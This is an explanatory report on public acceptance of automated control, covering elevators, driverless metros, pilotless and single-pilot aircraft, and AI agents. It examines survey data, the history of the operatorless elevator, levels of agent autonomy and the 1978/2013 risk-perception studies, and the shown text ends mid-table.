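# Why people accept automated control in some domains and resist it in others, and what this means for AI agents

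## What it means to accept automated control

Under automated control, a machine selects and carries out actions that a person would otherwise choose or perform. People accept this readily in some domains and refuse it in others, and the difference does not obviously depend on the danger. Passengers ride elevators with no operator and rarely think about it. Yet in Fortune (2024), the head of a pilots' union cited an International Transport Workers' Federation survey in which 76% of respondents would not feel comfortable on a plane without a pilot on board. YouGov's *How do Londoners feel about self-driving technology* found that most Londoners would be comfortable on self-driving trains, but its *How do Londoners feel about self-driving cars?* found that most feel uncomfortable about self-driving cars. The same person can accept AI agents, which plan and take a series of actions towards a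 user's goal, for some tasks and resist them for others. *US consumers embrace AI agents but fear money risk* (Bacudo, 2026) reported a survey in which 68% of US adults used an agent at least weekly for a personal task and 50% were uncomfortable letting one use their card details for a purchase they had requested, so at least 18% must belong to both groups.

### Support, willingness, use and trust

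These figures measure different things. "Acceptance" can mean support for a technology as public policy, willingness to use it oneself, or actual use. Headline writers also often confuse trust with acceptance.

A policy question concerns what other people should be allowed to do. In January, for example, YouGov (2026) asked 5,168 British adults whether fully driverless cars should be allowed on British roads. Someone can answer yes without ever intending to ride in one. Support also tends to come with conditions. Ardary (2026) reported in *Poll: Texans support autonomous vehicles* that Texans favour self-driving vehicles in principle but also want tougher safety rules and companies that are accountable for their cars.

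Willingness to use an automated system is a person's prediction about their own behavior, so it differs from a record of past use. Bishop (2026), in *5% of Americans say they've ridden in a driverless car*, reported both measures from a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 US adults: 5% had taken such a ride, and 71% said they would be not too or not at all comfortable doing so. Commercial services run in only a handful of American cities, so most people have never had the chance to take a ride, and the other 95% should not be counted as refusals.

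Batur and Pendyala's *America meets the self-driving car* reports a survey of 8,567 US adults, conducted in February and March 2026, that asked about several of these things. About 7% had ridden in a self-driving car, and 24.7% would feel comfortable riding alone in one. Roughly one in five supported public investment in the infrastructure, and a similar share trusted AI-powered transport to be more reliable. Comfort fell to 16.1% for rides shared with strangers. That drop has little to do with the machine, since people's answers about willingness depend on the whole situation, including the other passengers.

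People can also distrust an automated system without refusing to use it. In a YouGov poll of 1,002 US adults, 74% had little or no trust in driverless taxis, but only 53% said they wouldn't ride in one under any circumstances. So at least a fifth of the sample distrusted the taxis but didn't rule out riding in one.

Survey results vary even more for AI agents, partly because there is no settled definition of an agent. Bacudo's figure for weekly use is 68%, whereas Rijo (2026), in *40% of Americans would let AI agents act for them*, reported 8% from a survey of 7,675 US adults in June 2026. In that survey, 18% called agents a good idea and 40% would hand over at least one everyday task from a list, though no more than about 12% chose any single task. The published results do not include the definition of an agent that respondents saw. Both surveys come from companies with a commercial interest.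 SEON, which produced the 68% figure, sells fraud prevention, and Channel V Media, which produced the 8% figure, helps brands appear in AI answers. A gap this large probably reflects the wording of the questions more than any change in behaviour.

The word "trust" can be just as misleading. *Report claims most of us now trust a personal AI agent* (Hale, 2026) led with the finding that 74% trust a personal agent more than their best friend, but the summary beneath the headline said that only one consumer in ten trusts agents to complete transactions without approval.

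### Relying on a system without trusting it

In *Trust in automation* (2004), the engineers John Lee and Katrina See distinguished trust from reliance, and most later research uses their distinction. They defined trust as an attitude, a person's sense that an agent, human or machine, will serve their goals when the outcome is uncertain and they are vulnerable to failure. Reliance is the behaviour of letting the system act or following its output. They connected the two with a sequence borrowed from social psychology, in which beliefs about a system shape an attitude towards it, the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention becomes behaviour if circumstances allow.

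Circumstances often prevent people from relying on automation they trust. An operator may trust an automated controller and intend to use it, yet have no time to switch it on, or find that engaging it takes more effort than it saves. Workload and the operator's confidence in their own skill can also change reliance without changing trust. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026) cites experimental evidence that the complexity and uncertainty of a task changed how much people relied on AI systems, but not how much they trusted them.

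People also use systems they distrust when no other is available, as *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) describes, or when those systems are the most convenient. *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) found the latter among students choosing between AI and human help. The students considered their teaching assistants and instructors more accurate, but they took more of their questions to the AI, which was available at any hour and could not embarrass them. One said, "I know AI hallucinates and makes mistakes, but I can check it privately", but admitted to using it more than was probably wise. The study used interviews and think-aloud sessions, so it shows that the pattern exists but gives little indication of how common it is. YouGov's *Britons are concerned about AI* suggests that the pattern extends beyond students, since people in Britain worry about trust and privacy but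 half of them still use AI every week.

Philosophers also question whether "trust" is the right word for machines. People rely on a boat to stay afloat without thinking it has good intentions. *Healthy Distrust in AI systems* (2025) notes broad agreement that people rely on artefacts as much as on other people, but no such agreement that they trust artefacts. This doubt has some merit for elevators. A full elevator is good evidence that its passengers rely on the control system, but they may never have formed an attitude towards it.

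### How much control passes to the machine

A person can also accept a machine's help with a task but refuse to let it finish the task alone. Researchers therefore grade automation by level. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces the practice to Sheridan and Verplank's ten-level scale for operating undersea vehicles remotely. Later scales include the SAE levels of driving automation, which regulators and car makers use.

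For AI agents, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, proposed five levels, each named after the role that remains for the user. Their own example is a research report. Four of the levels look like this for someone booking three nights in Lisbon:

1. The user is an operator. The traveller runs the search and pays. The agent suggests cheaper dates or summarises hotel reviews, and nothing happens until the traveller acts on a suggestion.
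2. The user is a consultant. The agent plans the trip and does the work, stopping to ask whether an early flight is acceptable or whether the hotel must be central. The traveller can pause it and ask for changes.
3. The user is an approver. The agent chooses the flight and the hotel by itself. It comes back only when it gets stuck, or when it reaches a step that the traveller marked in advance, such as payment.
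4. The user is an observer. The agent books and pays, and if the airline cancels, it rebooks. The traveller can read the log or switch the agent off, and can do nothing in between.

The remaining role, collaborator, falls between operator and consultant. The traveller and the agent divide the work, and either can take over a piece of it. The software could be the same in every role. Feng and colleagues argue that autonomy is a design decision, separate from how capable the agent is and from what its tools let it do. An agent with a credit card that must ask before every click has wide powers but little autonomy, while a calculator program that runs all day unwatched has a lot of autonomy but can do very little.

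Level names can mean different things in different schemes. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) presents two schemes side by side, and the "consultant" is the AI in Morris and colleagues' scheme but the human in Feng and colleagues'. A low level also does not guarantee that a person is doing the thinking. *Defining AI Agents* warns of over-reliance even at Morris and colleagues' first level, and a traveller who accepts every suggestion without reading it has in effect given up the choice. Feng and colleagues see a similar danger for approvers, who may lose interest and approve whatever appears.

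Survey answers depend heavily on how much control the agent would have. Laguilles (2026), in *Australians wary of personal AI agents, survey finds*, reported that 26% of 1,442 Australian adults would consider using a personal agent and 51% would not. Half would not let an agent do any of ten common tasks without checking first. The task respondents were most willing to allow without a check was adding items to a shopping list, at 25%. A respondent who insists on checking has rejected the role of observer but may accept the role of approver.

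### When handing over a task pays

Whether this caution is sensible depends on the machine. Lee and See use "calibration" for the match between a person's trust in a system and what the system can do. Over-trust exceeds the system's capabilities, and under-trust falls short of them. (Lee and See call the shortfall "distrust", but this report uses "under-trust" because distrust of a bad machine is justified.) Trust can also be too general. An agent may be excellent at finding flights and poor at reading visa rules, so a traveller who trusts it equally with both will be wrong about at least one.

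A simple rule gives calibration something to be measured against. Delegation pays when:

*expected loss with the machine + cost of checking it < expected loss of doing the task oneself*

An expected loss is the probability of a mistake multiplied by the harm it would cause. The time a person spends doing the task also counts as a loss.

Suppose a traveller has to enter passenger details into booking forms. Filling in a form by hand takes her 15 minutes, worth $5, and 3% of her forms contain an error that costs $60 to fix, which adds an average of $1.80, for a total of $6.80 per form. If an agent fills in the form, she spends three minutes checking it, worth $1, and 2% of forms still contain an error, which adds $1.20, for a total of $2.20. But she believes that 20% of the agent's forms would still be wrong after her check, so she estimates the cost at $13 and refuses to use the agent. This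 is under-trust, and it costs her $4.60 per form. Any estimate below about 9.7% would have led her to delegate, so she could have made the right decision without an accurate estimate.

Now suppose she needs a non-refundable ticket for a journey with awkward transit rules, where a mistake costs $1,500. If she books it herself, she spends an hour, worth $20, and has a 1% chance of making a mistake, so her expected cost is $35. The agent makes a mistake 4% of the time, which gives an expected loss of $60. She lets it buy the ticket unsupervised because she over-trusts it, believing that its error rate is 0.5% and her expected loss only $7.50.

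In the second case, the traveller could still delegate if she checked the agent's work before approving it, rather than only observing. If a 12-minute check, worth $4 of her time, catches three-quarters of the agent's errors, the total loss falls to $19, which is low enough to justify delegating. But if she approves the work without reading it, the loss rises to $64, more than if she had no approval step.

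Human-factors specialists call the behaviours that result from these two mistakes disuse and misuse. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) set out to test whether people with low trust reject more correct AI advice and people with high trust accept more incorrect advice. Stated willingness also roughly follows the rule. In Rijo's figures, 12% would let an agent book a restaurant and 5% would let it buy a car.

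However, a refusal alone does not prove under-trust. The traveller might know exactly how good the agent is but overrate her own skill, or she might enjoy planning holidays. The rule also treats a tiny chance of death as interchangeable with frequent small losses, which many people do not, and it does not account for whether the loss falls on the person who delegated or on someone else.

### Four explanations and a rival

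Researchers and commentators have offered several reasons why acceptance differs between domains. Four are worth stating as hypotheses because they lead to different predictions.

The familiarity hypothesis holds that people accept automated control when they have experience with the technology, with the task, or with leaving the task to somebody else. In Batur and Pendyala's survey, 72% of people who had ridden in a self-driving car would be comfortable riding in one alone, compared with 21% of everyone else. But past riders are also younger, richer and better educated than average, and people who were already comfortable with the idea are more likely to have tried a ride.

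According to the perceived-controllability hypothesis, people resist automation where they believe their own skill or intervention could prevent harm, whether or not it actually could. Three in four of Batur and Pendyala's respondents wanted to be able to take manual control if something went wrong. Past riders wanted this just as much as people who had never ridden, which suggests that unfamiliarity alone doesn't explain the wish for control.

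According to the dread hypothesis, people may refuse automation where a failure would be catastrophic or fatal and arouse gut fear, even if failures are very rare.

According to the accountability hypothesis, people may accept a machine more easily when it is clear who must explain the harm it does, pay for it or be punished for it. This would fit the demands of the Texans in Ardary's report.

A rival explanation, which needs none of this psychology, is that domains differ in how well the machines perform and in what they offer the user. An elevator moves along a fixed shaft, while a car has to cope with pedestrians and weather. When YouGov offered Americans a driverless taxi at the same price and convenience as an ordinary one, 78% chose the human driver, which is hard to call irrational when the driverless taxi offered nothing extra. The bank UBS estimated that pilotless planes could save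 airlines $35 billion a year and cut American fares by perhaps a tenth, yet 54% of the 8,000 passengers in its survey would refuse to board, as Fortune (2017) reported. That discount may be too small to persuade them. On this view, people roughly do the calculation above and mostly get it right.

The rival explanation is hard to rule out because so much research has looked at one domain at a time. Pak et al. (2017), in *Does the domain of technology impact user trust*, observed that the leading models of trust gave reason to expect differences between domains, but earlier work had not compared domains within a single study. International comparisons help a little. Ipsos (2026) found people in 31 countries split 36% to 36% on whether they would feel safe in a self-driving car. In Asia-Pacific, 45% would feel safe, while people in Europe and North America were more doubtful. Roads and services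 also differ between those regions, so performance could still account for part of the gap.

Better evidence comes from cases where people's reactions change although the machine stays the same. In two online studies with a total of 2,431 participants, Wynns (2024) found that airline passengers felt less safe when pilots used the autopilot, and that this aversion was strongest in situations where autopilots have proven safe. In a further study of 1,208 people, describing the autopilot and the pilots as a team made passengers feel safer. The description led passengers to see the pilots as active supervisors, but it did not change the autopilot's performance.

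## Elevators, autopilots and driverless trains, 1900 to today

Elevator, train and airline passengers have always left the controls to someone else, so they lose no control when a machine replaces that person. Yet they have reacted very differently in the three cases. Hardly anyone misses the elevator operator, and dozens of cities run trains without drivers, but no airline flies passengers without pilots.

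### The elevator story and the records

Journalists often tell the history of the elevator as a story about fear. Henn, in *Remembering When Driverless Elevators Drew Skepticism*, gave the usual version on American public radio in 2015. The driverless elevator appeared in 1900, and people hated it. They walked in, saw no operator and walked out. Then New York's elevator operators went on strike in 1945, business stopped, and building owners demanded a change. Manufacturers won the public over with a soothing recorded voice, a big red stop button, and advertisements that showed children and grandmothers riding safely. By Henn's reckoning, the public took more than 50 years to become comfortable.

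Lee Gray, an elevator historian, told Henn about people walking out but gave no date or place. In writing about the technology, Gray attributes most of the delay to other causes.

Gray's *The History of Operatorless Elevators*, a 2023 series for the trade magazine Elevator World, describes the push-button elevators that the manufacturer Otis sold for private homes from 1898. The passenger pressed a button for a floor, and a drum geared to the motor tracked the car's position and stopped it at the right landing. The car could not move while a door was open. In a 1902 brochure, Otis promised that a child could operate the elevator "with entire safety" and included a drawing of a young girl on tiptoe reaching for a button. Another drawing shows a stop button. Otis was therefore using both the child and the stop button to reassure passengers four decades before the strike that supposedly prompted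 these reassurances.

These elevators suited homes and small apartment buildings but would have worked badly in a busy office. Gray explains that passengers had to open and close the doors by hand, and that the car answered one call at a time, so everyone else had to wait until the trip was over. It could also stop level with the landing reliably only at low speeds. A human operator could run a faster car, work the doors and pick people up along the way.

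Engineers solved these problems one at a time. Automatic levelling arrived in the early 1920s. On 21 May 1925, three Otis engineers applied to patent a system that needed no operator and could coordinate a group of elevators. According to Gray, each car collected passengers going its way, only one car answered each call, and extra cars came into service as demand grew. But passengers still had to close the doors, perhaps because manufacturers considered the powered doors of the time unsafe without an operator. Busy buildings typically used a version with an operator, who closed the doors while the machinery controlled where the car stopped.

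Building owners could save money by doing without elevator operators. Gray quotes a 1927 estimate from Otis that two elevators with round-the-clock service needed four operators, at a total cost of about $4,000 a year. Some buildings could save part of this with "dual control", which let an operator run the elevator at rush hour and passengers run it for the rest of the day. Owners who chose dual control expected tenants to ride without an operator in the evening, so tenants' fear was presumably not their reason for employing one in the morning.

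### What the 1945 strike changed

The historian Joshua Freeman writes in *Working Class New York* that 15,000 elevator operators, doormen, porters and other building workers walked out on 24 September 1945, and that more than 1.5 million people stayed off work for a week. The strikers wanted building owners to accept a contract that a federal labour panel had recommended. Henn mistakenly puts lost taxes at $100 million, which is Freeman's figure for the loss to the whole economy.

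Many of the people who missed work were supporting the strike. The Timaru Herald's *Liftmen Strike* (1945) reported that some office workers climbed the stairs of the Empire State Building, which normally had 72 elevators running. But a second cable in the same paper, *Commercial Life Paralysed* (1945), reported that 250,000 clothing workers were idle because they would not cross picket lines or would not climb to their workshops. Freeman describes respect for picket lines as an unwritten law in the garment trade. Automatic elevators could therefore have prevented only part of the lost output.

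The strikers won favourable terms, and the settlement included a ten-year peace agreement, according to SEIU 32BJ's own account, *Our History*. That would have made owners less worried about another strike. Gray notes in Elevator World (2023) that comparatively few modern operatorless elevators had been installed by 1953, eight years after the strike. The strike may have made owners keener on automation, but most were in no hurry to adopt it.

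### Evidence of fear in the 1950s

Elevators that could handle heavy traffic without an operator arrived around 1950. In *The Evolution of Elevators*, the Otis engineer Nichols dates automatic doors to 1948 and "the first operatorless elevator" to a Dallas office building in 1950. Nichols presumably means the first modern one for a large building, since Otis had sold operatorless elevators for homes half a century earlier.

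Even people in the industry disagreed about operatorless elevators. Elevator World's *1950s Innovations in Elevator Cab Design* describes a 1950 patent application by Joshua Shirley, an Otis construction supervisor who considered them impractical in busy offices. Shirley proposed moving the operators to a console on the ground floor, where they could watch each car on closed-circuit television and dispatch it. Charles Lerch, an elevator consultant, argued in a 1953 application that automatic elevators were substantially safer than manual ones because their doors and levelling did not depend on human judgment. Each man was promoting his own invention, but they disagreed about traffic and safety, and neither mentioned frightened passengers.

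The best evidence that people feared automatic elevators comes from The New Yorker in 1954, which Gray quotes in Elevator World's *Talking Elevators*. The magazine described the public as "leery" of self-service elevators. It reported that most elevators going into big new buildings could run automatically, but that owners would keep operators in them until tenants were brave enough to press the buttons. Technical limits therefore cannot explain why owners kept paying operators.

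This was a reporter's impression in a humorous article, and nobody seems to have surveyed passengers. Confusion may have mattered as much as fear. When Otis introduced its own talking elevator in 1955, an engineering magazine presented it as a way to keep passengers from being confused by the change. But one recorded message in the rival Westinghouse system began "Be calm", which suggests the company expected some alarm. Fear may well have kept operators in their jobs for a few years in the 1950s, but technical limits better explain why they kept them for the fifty years before that.

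### Automatic flight with pilots aboard

Airlines also automated gradually, but they never took the last step of removing the pilots. Early autopilots held an aircraft level and on course. In the 1950s, the crew on a long flight could include a navigator, a radio operator and a flight engineer as well as two pilots. Airlines dropped the three specialists as equipment took over their work. Today's pilots enter a route into a computer and the autopilot follows it for most of the journey. Many airliners can also land themselves. A retired captain quoted in *1 in 2 People Say They Won’t Fly In a Fully Automated Aircraft* (Nusca, 2017) explained that they could touch down, follow the centreline and brake, but not turn off the runway. Airbus has since demonstrated automatic taxiing and take-off in trials.

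Pilots now spend much of a flight monitoring these systems, and monitoring leads to errors of its own. They also handle what the automation cannot, such as an unusual fault or a diversion to the nearest suitable airport for a sick passenger.

Passengers have had decades of experience with autopilots, but most surveys find that they do not want to fly without pilots. A 2017 UBS survey found most passengers unwilling, though UBS thought this might change by the middle of the century. *Passenger Attitudes to Flying on a Single-Pilot Commercial Aircraft* (Stewart and Harris, 2019) cites two earlier surveys, in which 10.5% of respondents would have flown on a pilotless aircraft in 2003 and 34.8% were more likely than not to do so in 2015. The two surveys used different questions and samples, so these figures are not reliable evidence of a steady rise in acceptance.

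In the more recent *Feasibility and Challenges of Pilotless Passenger Aircraft* (2025), researchers at Kingston University London report a lower figure. Of the 312 passengers they surveyed, 23% would definitely or probably board a pilotless aircraft, while 61% were unlikely to. They recruited respondents online and through social media, and 93% were aged 18 to 34, so the sample cannot represent air travellers in general. If young people are more open to new technology, the figure for all passengers could be even lower.

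The same passengers were much more willing to fly when the researchers asked them to suppose that pilotless aircraft had a better safety record than aircraft with human pilots, with 78% saying they were likely or highly likely to do so. Taken at face value, this result means that most of the reluctance came from missing evidence, as the performance explanation would predict. But it is easy to accept a hypothetical safety record in a questionnaire, and passengers might not believe a real one when an airline presented it to them.

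Such a record would also be hard to build. The Kingston researchers put the reliability target for airliners at about one failure per billion flight hours. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft, each flying ten hours a day, would need about 274 years to fly a billion hours. Showing that pilotless aircraft crash less often than piloted ones would take fewer hours, since accidents have many causes besides equipment failure, but it would still take a great deal of pilotless flying. The researchers therefore recommend starting with cargo.

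Pilots are more sceptical than passengers. The Kingston researchers also questioned 15 pilots, and 12 opposed removing pilots entirely, although 14 agreed that automation had made flying safer. Pilots know the systems well, but they also have jobs to protect, and about 70% saw pilotless aircraft as a long-term threat to employment. *Pilot Acceptance of Reduced Crew Operations in Commercial Aviation* reports a separate survey in which pilots who trusted automation more were more willing to accept smaller crews, while worry about job security had no significant effect. This is some evidence that self-interest is not the main reason for pilots' resistance, though they may not want to admit to self-interest in a survey.

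### One pilot instead of two

People object less to removing one pilot than to removing both. Stewart and Harris surveyed 117 people in the UK and found that 45.9% would be willing to take a short flight with a single pilot. In the focus groups that preceded the survey, many of the worries were about the remaining pilot, such as what would happen if he or she had a heart attack or got tired. Every group brought up the Germanwings crash of 2015, in which a pilot deliberately flew an airliner into a mountain. These participants saw the second pilot as a safeguard against the first pilot as well as against the computer. Some were more comfortable with a single pilot if someone on the ground could take over.

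United States rules still require airlines to fly with at least two pilots. European rules also require two on commercial flights in all turbojets and in any aircraft with more than nine passenger seats, as Rutten, Zon and Roelen (2025) explain in *Final Report on Risk Assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs*, a study for the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA).

Aircraft manufacturers had asked EASA to consider "extended minimum-crew operations", in which one pilot flies alone during part of the cruise while the other sleeps. Pilots can already nap in their seats for up to 45 minutes, but the proposed rest periods would last 120 to 150 minutes. Rutten and colleagues drew on earlier research and experiments in flight simulators, and found that a pilot who has just woken up may need up to 35 minutes to become fully alert, a long time in an emergency. Most participants in one experiment also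 found it hard to keep to the recovery period, and captains in particular found it unrealistic to stay uninvolved.

The study concluded that an equivalent level of safety "cannot be sufficiently demonstrated" with current cockpits, according to AIN's *EASA pauses its single pilot operations research* (2025). The researchers could not judge how well the systems meant to support a lone pilot would work, because manufacturers had not given them the details, so the finding does not prove that the idea is unsafe. EASA wants more research and new technology before it goes further. Meanwhile, it is moving towards specific requirements for AI in cockpits, according to Ryan's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (2026).

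In September 2026 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) withdrew exemptions that had let one pilot fly certain older Cessna Citation business jets. Daleo (2026) reported in *FAA Weighs Restoring Citation Single-Pilot Operations* that the agency had found widespread non-compliance and a higher accident rate with one pilot. By October it was open to restoring the exemptions in another form, with extra training and possibly changes to the aircraft.

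Manufacturers are still pursuing long-haul flights with one pilot at the controls, and unions are still fighting them. *Aviation workers unite to keep two pilots on every flight*, published by the International Transport Workers' Federation (ITF) in December 2026, announced that cabin crew, engineers and air traffic controllers would join the pilots' campaign. Because the ITF opposes smaller crews, its own survey of passengers should be treated with some caution, although independent surveys have found similar results.

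### Trains without drivers

Early automatic trains, much like the elevators of the 1920s, still carried an operator. In 1962 New York tried an automatic train on the short line between Times Square and Grand Central, with a motorman aboard in case of trouble. London's Victoria line opened in 1968 with trains that ran automatically between stations, while an operator in the cab worked the doors and pressed a button to start the train.

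Kobe in Japan opened a driverless urban line in 1981, and Lille in France opened a driverless metro in 1983. Vancouver followed in the mid-1980s. London's Docklands Light Railway, which opened in 1987, runs trains that have no driver's cab but carry an attendant. Paris opened the driverless Line 14 in 1998 and later converted Line 1, its oldest metro line. During the changeover in 2011 and 2012, trains with and without drivers shared the Line 1 track.

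Passengers kept using Line 1, and it remained one of the busiest lines in the city. This is good evidence that they relied on it but weaker evidence that they trusted it, because many commuters had no equally fast way to get to work. YouGov's survey finding that most Londoners would be comfortable on self-driving trains suggests that people don't merely put up with them.

A metro is much easier to automate than a car or an aircraft. It runs on a closed track with no cross traffic, and its signalling system keeps the trains apart. Many lines have platform doors that keep people off the track, while others, such as Vancouver's, use sensors to detect intruders. If a train loses contact with the control system, it can brake and wait for instructions. Stopping is usually safe, though a fire in a tunnel is an important exception.

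In 1993 a driverless train in Osaka failed to stop at the end of the line and hit the buffers, injuring around 200 people. The line later went back to running without drivers, and Tokyo opened a driverless line in 1995.

### Comparing the three

| | Elevator | Driverless metro | Pilotless airliner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible fallback | Stop button, alarm or phone | Emergency alarm or intercom, sometimes an attendant | No pilot aboard; possibly a controller on the ground |
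| If the system fails | Stop and wait | Usually stop and wait | Keep flying until it can land |
| Worst possible failure | Death of the people in one car | Collision or fire with many deaths | Death of everyone aboard and people on the ground |
| Who chooses automation | Building owner | Transport authority | Airline and manufacturer, with regulators' approval |
| Experience by 2026 | 128 years in homes, about 76 in busy buildings | 45 years | None in airline service |

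Who decides to automate does little to explain why people accept some of these systems and resist others. Passengers rarely have a say in whether elevators, planes or trains are automated, except for homeowners who bought their own elevators.

Experience with automation fits the pattern better, but it is partly a result of acceptance. Pilotless airliners have no passenger record because nobody has allowed them to carry passengers. The first people to ride driverless trains in Kobe had no long record to reassure them either. Experience also isn't enough by itself, since decades of autopilots haven't made passengers more comfortable without pilots. This may be because passengers give the pilots credit for the autopilot's work.

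A visible fallback can reassure people without making them much safer. In 2009 a Washington metro train under automatic control hit a stopped train that the signalling system had failed to detect. The operator applied the emergency brake too late, and nine people died. Operators then drove Washington's trains by hand for the next 15 years. An elevator's stop button also gives passengers limited control, since it cannot get them to their floor. But stopping is usually all a fallback needs to do on an elevator or a train, whereas in the air a person or system has to keep flying the aircraft.

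Of elevators, trains and aircraft, aircraft have the most frightening failures, give passengers the least chance to intervene, and are the hardest to automate completely. This makes it hard to separate dread and perceived control, which psychologists have measured directly, from a sensible judgment about performance. The 2003 survey that Stewart and Harris cite offers a partial test because it asked about different uses of the same technology. It found that 10.5% of respondents would fly on a pilotless aircraft, while 50.5% found one acceptable for cargo. People evidently object less when they are not on board, but this could be because they feel less dread or because a cargo plane crash would kill fewer people.

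## How researchers measured which risks people fear, from 1969

Since 1969 researchers have tried to measure which dangers people will accept and why. They began with accident records and then asked people to rate dozens of hazards.

### Starr's inference from behaviour

In *Social Benefit versus Technological Risk* (1969), the engineer Chauncey Starr asked how much risk of death a society will accept in exchange for the benefits of a technology. He argued that societies reach an acceptable balance by trial, error and correction. If so, accident statistics already show what people are willing to accept. This approach, which infers what people want from what they do, is known as "revealed preferences".

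Starr estimated the risk of each activity from the deaths it caused and put a dollar value on its benefit. He plotted voluntary activities, such as skiing, separately from involuntary ones, such as living with electric power. At similar levels of benefit, the voluntary activities were about 1,000 times as dangerous, so Starr concluded that the public would accept roughly 1,000 times as much risk when it was voluntary. He also found that acceptable risk rose with about the third power of the benefit, so people might accept eight times the risk for twice the benefit.

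In *Revealed Preferences*, Otway and Cohen (1975) reanalysed Starr's data and got different results. Starr's involuntary curve had only four points: motor vehicles, commercial aviation, electric power and natural hazards. Starr had assigned no benefit to natural hazards, so that point's position was arbitrary. When they left it out, risk rose with about the sixth power of benefit for involuntary activities and the 1.8 power for voluntary ones. The two curves crossed, so no single ratio could describe the gap between them.

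The results also depended heavily on how Starr valued benefits. He put the benefit of electricity at about $1,000 per American per year, based on the economic output that would be lost without it. Otway and Cohen pointed out that a different but equally reasonable method gave about $100. Under Starr's third-power rule, a tenfold change in benefit changes the acceptable risk by a factor of 1,000, as large as the gap he reported between voluntary and involuntary risks.

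A more basic objection is that people act on how dangerous they think an activity is, not on its accident record. They may also put up with a risk because they can't afford anything safer. Otway and Cohen still thought personal control and the chance to avoid a risk probably mattered, but they considered any numerical ratio speculative.

### Asking people to rate hazards

In 1978 the psychologists Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and three colleagues tried asking people directly. They recruited 76 people, members of the League of Women Voters in Oregon and their husbands, and gave them a list of 30 activities and technologies that ranged from bicycles and food colouring to surgery and nuclear power. Fox-Glassman and Weber (2016), in *What makes risk acceptable?*, describe the procedure in detail because they repeated it:

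1. Some participants judged only the risk of dying from each item, and others judged only its benefit to society. They ranked the 30 items, gave the lowest a score of 10 and scored the rest in proportion, so an item with a score of 20 was twice as risky or beneficial as the lowest.
2. All participants then decided whether the present risk of each item was acceptable. If they thought it was too high, they stated how many times safer the item should be. If they thought it could be higher, they stated how many times riskier it could be.
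3. They rated every item on nine seven-point scales. These covered whether the risk was voluntary, immediate, known to the people exposed, known to science, avoidable through personal skill or diligence, and new. The last three asked whether it killed people one at a time or in large numbers, whether people could think about it calmly or dreaded it, and how likely an accident was to be fatal.
4. The researchers averaged the participants' ratings, which gave them a table of 30 hazards by nine scales, and used factor analysis to look for patterns in it.

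Factor analysis is useful here because the nine scales overlap. Hazards that people consider involuntary, for example, also tend to be ones they consider uncontrollable. The analysis finds the weighted combination of scales that captures as much as possible of the variation between hazards. It then finds a second combination, uncorrelated with the first, that captures as much as possible of what remains. These combinations are the factors. Each scale has a "loading" on each factor, which is the correlation between the two and runs from −1 to 1. The share of the total variation that a factor explains is:

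*sum of its nine squared loadings ÷ 9*

In 1978 the first factor explained 59% of the variation and the second 21%. Researchers later called them unknown risk and dread risk. These names are interpretations, and they would have fitted the 1978 data only loosely, because the scale for gut-level dread loaded slightly more heavily on the unknown factor than on the dread factor.

Later studies with more hazards and scales made the division clearer, and Slovic summarised them in *Science* in 1987. In his summary, dread risk covers hazards that are uncontrollable, catastrophic, fatal and dreaded, and whose risks and benefits fall on different people. Unknown risk covers hazards that are new, unobservable, delayed in their effects and poorly understood. Slovic reported that people wanted stricter regulation of hazards with higher dread scores.

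*Rating the Risks*, from the same line of research, compared how ordinary people and experts judged risk. Students and members of the League ranked nuclear power as the riskiest of the 30 items, while experts ranked it much lower. The experts' judgments closely followed each hazard's annual death toll and were unrelated to any of the nine scales. Ordinary people's judgments followed the death toll only moderately. Ratings of dread and lethality, combined with people's own estimates of deaths in normal and disastrous years, predicted those judgments almost perfectly.

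### Repeating the survey in 2013

Fox-Glassman and Weber repeated the study online in August 2013. They recruited 83 Americans and excluded eight who had not read the instructions, which left 33 who judged risks first and 42 who judged benefits first. People ranked the 30 hazards in much the same order as in the 1978 results, with a rank correlation of 0.83 for risk and 0.91 for benefit.

The two factors also reappeared, but the scales contributed to them differently:

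| High end of the scale | Unknown, 1978 | Unknown, 2013 | Dread, 1978 | Dread, 2013 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Involuntary | 0.89 | 0.64 | 0.03 | 0.65 |
| Delayed | 0.70 | 0.83 | −0.45 | −0.18 |
| Unknown to those exposed | 0.88 | 0.98 | −0.39 | 0.03 |
| Unknown to science | 0.88 | 0.85 | −0.28 | −0.10 |
| Controllable | −0.83 | −0.34 | −0.24 | −0.88 |
| Old | −0.87 | −0.88 | 0.14 | −0.31 |
| Kills many at once | 0.62 | −0.18 | 0.55 | 0.85 |
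| Dreaded | 0.67 | −0.20 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| Fatal | 0.11 | −0.70 | 0.91 | 0.67 |

The dread factor explained 37% of the variation in 2013, up from 21% in 1978, while the unknown factor's share fell from 59% to 47%. In 1978 dread risk mostly reflected how deadly an accident would be. By 2013 it also reflected whether people thought the risk was involuntary and beyond their control. The dread factor had become better at distinguishing hazards from one another, but this doesn't mean that people had become more fearful, since the average rating for gut-level dread was almost the same in both years (2.85 and 2.84 out of 7).

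Fox-Glassman and Weber warn that both samples were too small to compare the factors statistically. The samples also differed, with civic-minded Oregonians in one and online workers from across the country in the other. The changes in the table could reflect differences between these groups as much as changes over time.

These results also make it harder to test perceived controllability and dread as separate explanations for resistance to automation, because lack of control was one of the largest components of dread risk in the 2013 data. When survey respondents resist automating "dreaded" tasks, the reason may be that they feel powerless in those tasks.

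### Why people wanted safer cars but not safer planes

The simplest version of the controllability hypothesis predicts that people will tolerate a hazard if they feel in control of it. The 2013 participants' answers about acceptable risk do not fit this prediction well.

Fox-Glassman and Weber turned each answer into a safety ratio. They scored an answer as 1 if the participant found the present risk acceptable, 8 if the participant wanted the activity to be eight times safer, and 0.5 if the participant would accept twice the risk. They then took the geometric mean, which limits the effect of extreme answers. For those three answers it would be the cube root of 1 × 8 × 0.5, or about 1.6. A mean above 1 means people want the activity to be safer, and a mean below 1 means they would accept more risk.

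| | Controllable (out of 7) | Kills many at once (out of 7) | Dreaded (out of 7) | Safety ratio, judged risk first | Safety ratio, judged benefit first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motor vehicles | 4.4 | 4.1 | 2.6 | 7.9 | 4.7 |
| Commercial aviation | 2.7 | 6.0 | 4.5 | 0.7 | 0.8 |
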